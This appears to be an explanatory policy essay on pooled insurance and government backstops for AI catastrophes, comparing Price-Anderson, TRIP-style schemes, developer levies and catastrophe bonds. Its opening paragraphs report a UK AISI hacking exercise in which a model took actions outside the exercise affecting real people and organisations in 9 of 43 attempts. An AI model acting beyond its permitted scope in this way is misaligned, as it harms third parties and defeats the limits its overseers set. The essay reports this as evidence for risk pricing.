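A government can test models from every developer in the same way, and developers don't choose or pay it. In one government test, Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards against misuse. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

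That is 21% of attempts, but there were so few attempts that the true rate for this exercise could be from about 11% to 35%. As with OpenAI's July tests, the rate for ordinary customers could be far lower, so a pool could not use the 21% directly as the yearly chance of a claim. But if the institute ran the same exercise on five developers' models and one model left the exercise ten times as often as the rest, the pool would have good reason to charge that model's developer more. Regular results would also give the experts in Trout's survey better evidence than reputation.

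Tests can more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder tasks. A government would face the same difficulty, possibly with fewer experts. Leading AI companies generally have more technical expertise and money than the officials who oversee them, according to an article in Lawfare.

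Unlike METR and private insurers, a government can pass a law requiring developers to grant access. Pool inspectors, bound to secrecy as bank supervisors are, could then examine the evidence that developers now withhold from the public. They could compare developers' monitoring and set fees accordingly, without revealing one developer's secrets to another.

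## How proposed AI pools would handle losses of different sizes

Most proposals divide the cost of an AI disaster into layers. Private insurers pay a fixed amount first, the AI industry pays the next part, and the government pays some or all of the rest.

### Four proposals

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage for the United States. The law would require frontier developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare disasters.

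*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability law. The scheme would also apply to AI in health care and self-driving vehicles. Henson had already suggested such cover in *‘I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds’* (2024), which examined whether the law should treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity.

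In July 2026, Trout and colleagues outlined layered cover for AI catastrophes that combines insurers, a mutual owned by frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and the government. Gregory Allen's paper for CSIS, published in September, recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop but introduce it in stages.

| | Stetler | Henson | Trout and colleagues | Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
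| Who takes part | Frontier developers, by law | Makers of products that use AI | Frontier developers, through a mutual | Developers and insurers |
| Who pays first | Private insurers, with an industry pool for recurring losses | Private insurers, if the scheme follows Price-Anderson | Private insurers, then the mutual and investors | A private layer, then the industry |
| Amounts | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | Illustrative proportions only | $500m, then "low tens of billions" |
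| What the state covers | Rare, extreme losses | Losses beyond private cover | Losses above the private layers | Losses above the private layers |
| What the state asks in return | Eligibility rules that it can tighten | Oversight | Security measures, disclosure, perhaps premiums | That developers and insurers keep a stake in each loss |

Allen credits the amounts to Trout and colleagues but seems to have misread them. The only dollar figures in their discussion of layers, about $500m from insurers and $13bn from the industry, describe the nuclear scheme. Neither paper calculates how much AI developers should provide.

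Stetler's middle tier also differs from the others in that it would pay for recurring losses. In the nuclear scheme, the industry pays only after a very large accident. Insurers already cover recurring losses fairly well, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers member-owned insurers a plausible way to cover them where the members use AI in similar ways. But if the industry pool pays only for recurring losses, the government might have to step in as soon as a developer's private policy runs out. With a $500m policy, a single $5bn accident could cost taxpayers $4.5bn.

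### How Price-Anderson divides a nuclear loss

Most of these proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has extended to 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the Act's layers of coverage, with figures for July 2025.

1. Each reactor site carries $500m of private liability insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158m per reactor, or $15bn in total. This is a retrospective assessment, a charge agreed in advance that falls due only after an accident.
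3. If that may not be enough, each owner owes up to 5% more, about $7.9m per reactor.
4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide further relief.

The law caps the nuclear industry's liability at about $16.3bn, the total of the private layers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Trout and colleagues say the government covers the top layer, but Congress has promised only to consider doing so. An AI scheme "like Price-Anderson" could therefore mean either an unlimited guarantee for victims or a cap on what they can collect.

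The private layer is cheap, costing a site with one reactor about $1.1m a year on average, or 0.22% of the $500m limit. This premium would equal the expected annual loss if an accident used up the whole policy once every 455 years.

The scheme's main test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140m available and quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They paid about $71m in total, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Other reactor owners paid nothing because the claims stayed within the first layer.

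The second layer would also pay out slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) gives the most an owner could owe in a year as $19m per reactor, or about $1.9bn across the 102 reactors then in the scheme. The regulator has since adjusted the limits for inflation, as the law requires at least every five years. The yearly limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but victims of a $15bn accident could wait years unless somebody lent the money.

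### Why some authors prefer it to TRIP

Under TRIP, the government pays most of an insurer's losses above its deductible and may later collect the money from commercial policyholders in general. Under Price-Anderson, the companies that create the risk must pay before taxpayers do. Allen wants federal money to sit above the industry's own capital instead of replacing it, so that developers and insurers still lose money in a disaster. (One of the paper's key judgments nonetheless calls for a "TRIA-style backstop".)

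Trout and colleagues call TRIP a subsidy and point out that Price-Anderson has brought the government modest net revenue. Unlike TRIP, Price-Anderson covers accidents. Because other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, insurers know where their nuclear exposure is.

The contrast with TRIP is less sharp over who ultimately pays. After most attacks, the government would recover everything it had paid under TRIP, plus 40%. Under a nuclear-style scheme for AI, taxpayers would bear the top layer of losses unless the law added a similar recoupment.

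### Three losses

Suppose that under a scheme, insurers pay the first $500m of losses, five frontier developers split the next $20bn equally, and the government pays the rest. These amounts are illustrative.

| Loss | Insurers | Developers together | Each developer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $0.5bn | $4.5bn | $0.9bn | Nothing |
| $50bn | $0.5bn | $20bn | $4bn | $29.5bn |
| $1tn | $0.5bn | $20bn | $4bn | $979.5bn |

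The scheme would use private money to pay all the victims' claims from the $5bn loss, even though they would total a hundred times the highest limit on today's specialist AI policies. The developers could arrange this cover through a mutual, without a government guarantee, if they were willing to join.

The government would pay $29.5bn (59%) of the $50bn loss. Trout and colleagues call risks of roughly $50bn or more "societal-scale", meaning that conventional insurers can hardly cover them. If the law required the five developers to repay the government over ten years, each would owe another $590m a year before interest.

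For a $1tn loss, insurers and developers would together pay about 2%. Doubling the developers' layer to $40bn would reduce the government's bill by only 2%. A cap would reduce it much more. With TRIP's limit of $100bn for all payers combined, the government would pay $79.5bn, and victims rather than taxpayers would bear the other $900bn.

An engineered disease could cost even more. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that direct, health-related losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10tn in the United States alone. Insurers and developers would cover 0.2% of a $10tn loss, and a pool with a $100bn cap would cover 1%. Such estimates usually include a money value for early deaths and lasting illness, so a pool that paid only for medical bills and lost wages would owe much less.

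Part of the cost of any disaster never becomes an insurance claim. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150bn in 2026 dollars, including lost economic output. Deaths account for $14bn of this and property for $42bn. They attribute most of the rest to people spending less out of fear. A pool would not compensate, for example, a restaurant in another city for customers who stayed at home.

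### Five developers are not 95 reactors

A pool would need 127 members to raise $20bn at the nuclear rate of $158m per member. AI Frontiers counts five major American developers that might take part in a shared scheme: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. If they split the $20bn equally, each would owe $4bn, about 25 times the charge per reactor.

The nuclear charge is spread across fewer companies than there are reactors, because one company can own many. An owner of 20 reactors would owe about $3.2bn, but would also have the income from all 20.

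Some developers could pay a $4bn share much more easily than others. Meta and Alphabet each earn far more than that every year from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable older business, and $4bn is well over twice the copyright settlement that Anthropic paid partly from its own funds. If two of the five developers couldn't pay, the other three would each owe $6.7bn, or the government would have to cover another $8bn.

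Payment by instalments, as in the nuclear scheme, would help. A developer that paid $500m a year would clear its debt in eight years. Victims couldn't wait that long, so the Treasury would probably lend the developers' $20bn up front and lose whatever a developer still owed if it went bankrupt.

Reactors are also easier to keep in a scheme than AI companies. San Onofre Unit 1 in California no longer operates but still takes part as one of the 95. A failed AI company may leave little behind, and a successful one might move its research abroad.

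Developers could pay into a fund before any loss occurs. At $200m a year each, five developers would need 20 years to collect $20bn, ignoring investment returns. At $1bn a year each they would need four years, but AI Frontiers estimates that such companies spend only hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. A government could instead ask for bank guarantees or other security, which would cost developers less than paying in the full amount but would still use up some of their credit.

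### The disaster may ruin the companies that must pay

A developer worth $200bn could raise $4bn by selling investors a stake of about 2%. If a disaster cut its value by 90%, it would have to sell about 20% to raise the same amount, and it might not find buyers. The fall in value would also make banks reluctant to lend to it.

Its income might disappear as well. Customers could stop using AI for important work, or the government could order models offline, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Nuclear operators face a similar problem. People still need electricity after an accident, but governments may close undamaged reactors, as Japan's did after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

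Trout and colleagues also worry about the wider economy. They cite estimates that leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT's launch, and that technology companies are spending about $400bn a year on AI infrastructure. If a catastrophe destroyed confidence in AI, share prices could fall sharply and lenders throughout the economy could become cautious. Insurers invest their premiums, so even those that had excluded AI from all their policies would lose money.

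This wouldn't happen after every large loss. If one company's model failed because of a mistake its rivals hadn't made, the rivals might gain customers and pay their shares easily. The danger is greatest when the disaster reveals a fault common to all the leading models, or when the public and the government react as though it had.

### What a government can absorb

A government can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt by taxing people who never bought cover from it. If the United States borrowed the $979.5bn at 4% interest and repaid it in equal instalments over 30 years, it would pay about $57bn a year, which is a large sum but one Congress could raise.

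People who want to fix other insurance markets also hope to use this advantage. In March 2026, the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution proposed US Re, a federal reinsurer for American home insurance that would rely on federal borrowing capacity, according to Insurance Journal's *Is a Federal Reinsurance Backstop the Answer to Home Insurance Challenges?* (2026).

The calculation for AI assumes that the economy remains largely intact. Federal revenue is roughly $5tn a year. If a disaster permanently reduced it by 10%, the government would lose about $500bn a year, almost nine times the annual cost of repaying the loan. Lenders would also want a higher interest rate from the government. A guarantee credible for a $1tn loss in an otherwise healthy economy may therefore be worth much less when the whole economy is failing.

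No pool could compensate for human extinction, or for any disaster that left the government unable to collect taxes, even if many people survived. A pool can help with these risks only beforehand, by making developers more careful.

An American pool would also leave much of the world uncovered. A country without frontier developers would have nobody to charge to fund a pool of its own, though its people might suffer as much as Americans. Treaties provide for cross-border payments after nuclear accidents, but the amounts are small. The one the United States belongs to would add at most about $57m after an American accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

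### Catastrophe bonds as extra capital

Catastrophe bonds are a good way to cover disasters that may bankrupt the developers who must pay for them. Investors put up the money in advance, so a pool could draw on it after a disaster whether or not the developers were solvent.

The bonds would be small. AI Frontiers roughly estimates that they would start at $350m to $500m and could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within several years if regulators required them and investors gained confidence. In the illustrative scheme, a $500m bond placed above the developers' layer would reduce the government's share of a $50bn loss from $29.5bn to $29bn, and a $5bn bond would reduce it to $24.5bn.

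Bonds are also expensive. AI Frontiers assumes yearly payments of 10% to 14%, so $5bn of bonds would cost $500m to $700m a year. Per dollar of cover, that is roughly 45 to 65 times what nuclear insurers charge for their $500m. The risks differ, but bond investors also have to set aside the full amount, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to support many policies. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

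Investors would need a clear rule for when they lose their money. A hurricane bond can depend on measured wind speed, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that AI has no equivalent measure. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow after a defined technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms who is liable. This would protect the money from the developer's other creditors, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

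Bonds would probably be most useful as security for part of what the developers owe. A bond could cover the first $5bn of their $20bn and give the pool cash in the early months while they arranged to pay the rest.

### Who benefits from the government's guarantee?

Critics object that a backstop subsidises a dangerous activity. Suppose a developer with $30bn of assets and no insurance causes a $50bn loss. Without a pool, victims would collect $30bn and the developer's owners would lose their entire stake. Under the illustrative scheme, if the law limited the developer's liability to its share of the assessment, as Price-Anderson does, victims would collect the full $50bn and the owners would lose only $4bn.

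Taxpayers pay $29.5bn of the difference, the four other developers pay $16bn and insurers pay $0.5bn. Of this $46bn, $20bn goes to victims who would otherwise have received nothing, and $26bn in effect protects the owners of the company that caused the disaster.

The usual reply is that governments already bear these losses without charging for them. Trout and colleagues call the government the insurer of last resort in practice, because it can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let critical industries collapse. If it commits in advance to covering these losses, it can at least ask for something in return. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce.

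This is a good argument for a guarantee to victims but a weaker one for relieving developers, because a government that improvises after a disaster can help victims while letting the responsible company go bankrupt. The government could pay victims promptly and then recover as much as possible from the developer, so that its owners still stood to lose the whole $30bn.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends a cap on liability but would set it well above what developers could pay themselves and require them to insure up to it. By this standard, a $4bn limit for a company with $30bn is too low. Trout also argues that a cap far above $200bn would do little to make developers more careful and would mainly make them do less. Trout considers this a drawback because frontier AI may benefit many people who don't pay for it, though someone who thinks the industry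 is moving too fast would welcome it.

The reply that governments already bear the risk also holds only if they charge for it. In the earlier invented example, with losses of $10bn, $100bn and $500bn, the illustrative scheme would divide the average annual loss as follows.

| Chance of the $500bn loss | Insurers and developers | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 a year | $151m | $399m |
| 1 in 200 a year | $244m | $2,557m |

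Each of five developers would therefore have to pay about $80m to $510m a year to cover the government's expected cost. If the government charged nothing, it would give the industry 73% to 91% of its catastrophe cover for free.

Insurers don't always welcome federal help. Insurance Journal reported that when the Hamilton Project proposed US Re, Dave Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected that it didn't address the reasons home insurance had become expensive, such as growing risk and poor building codes. An AI backstop without safety conditions would be open to the same criticism, since it would change who pays for a disaster but not how likely one is.

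### Before a disaster or after it?

Trout and colleagues want governments and insurers to prepare now. They warn that a catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. After the September 11 attacks, insurers withdrew cover, which held up construction until Congress acted. A pool that already existed could keep policies on sale while the economy recovered.

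Acting early would also spare officials from designing a scheme in a crisis. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) lists avoiding improvised bailouts among TRIP's benefits. The government can make its guarantee conditional on better safeguards before a disaster, but afterwards it would be under pressure to pay at once, and developers would have less reason to accept conditions.

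Allen warns that a backstop created before there is loss data would be "authorized in the dark". Allen proposes that the government first build a database of AI incidents and have state regulators map which losses insurers actually exclude. Congress could then see whether a backstop is necessary and where private cover stops. Allen says the backstop would never pay out, and so would cost nothing, if the market develops by itself, as Abraham and Sharkey expect. That overlooks the possibility that developers may take more risk because the guarantee exists.

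The private market could change quickly. Trout and colleagues think individual companies could buy cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. A law that fixed the insurers' layer at $500m today might soon leave the AI industry and taxpayers with losses that private insurers would have accepted.

Waiting for data makes sense for decisions about that lower layer, but it helps much less with the top one. Thousands of reports about wrong refunds and leaked records would reveal little about the chance of a $500bn loss, and data on catastrophes will come only after some have happened.

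Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act 22 years before the accident at Three Mile Island, because private insurers wouldn't cover commercial nuclear reactors on their own, and its limits have risen since. A law for AI could likewise settle now who pays, in what order, and for which events, and require officials to revise the amounts regularly as the insurance market and the developers grow.

A state backstop for AI losses would be politically difficult to create. Parliament and Congress created or backed terrorism schemes only after attacks had led insurers to withdraw cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* judged in May 2026 that a TRIA-style backstop could cover the largest losses of any option but had the weakest political prospects, because no AI event had yet forced governments to act.

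American legislators have concentrated on audits and reporting. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. As Allen describes it, companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500m in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier to check them every six months. Fines could reach $1m per violation per day. Allen describes no compensation fund or guarantee in the draft, though a future pool could use the draft's definition of a large developer to decide who must join.

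China has gone further in using insurance to support AI, but the government's main aim is to speed up the adoption of new technology. Guidelines issued in March 2026 call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised insurance in priority technology sectors, starting in three regions. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers claims that AI-generated content has infringed intellectual property, misused a person's likeness or damaged a reputation. These are ordinary losses that a private insurer could also bear.
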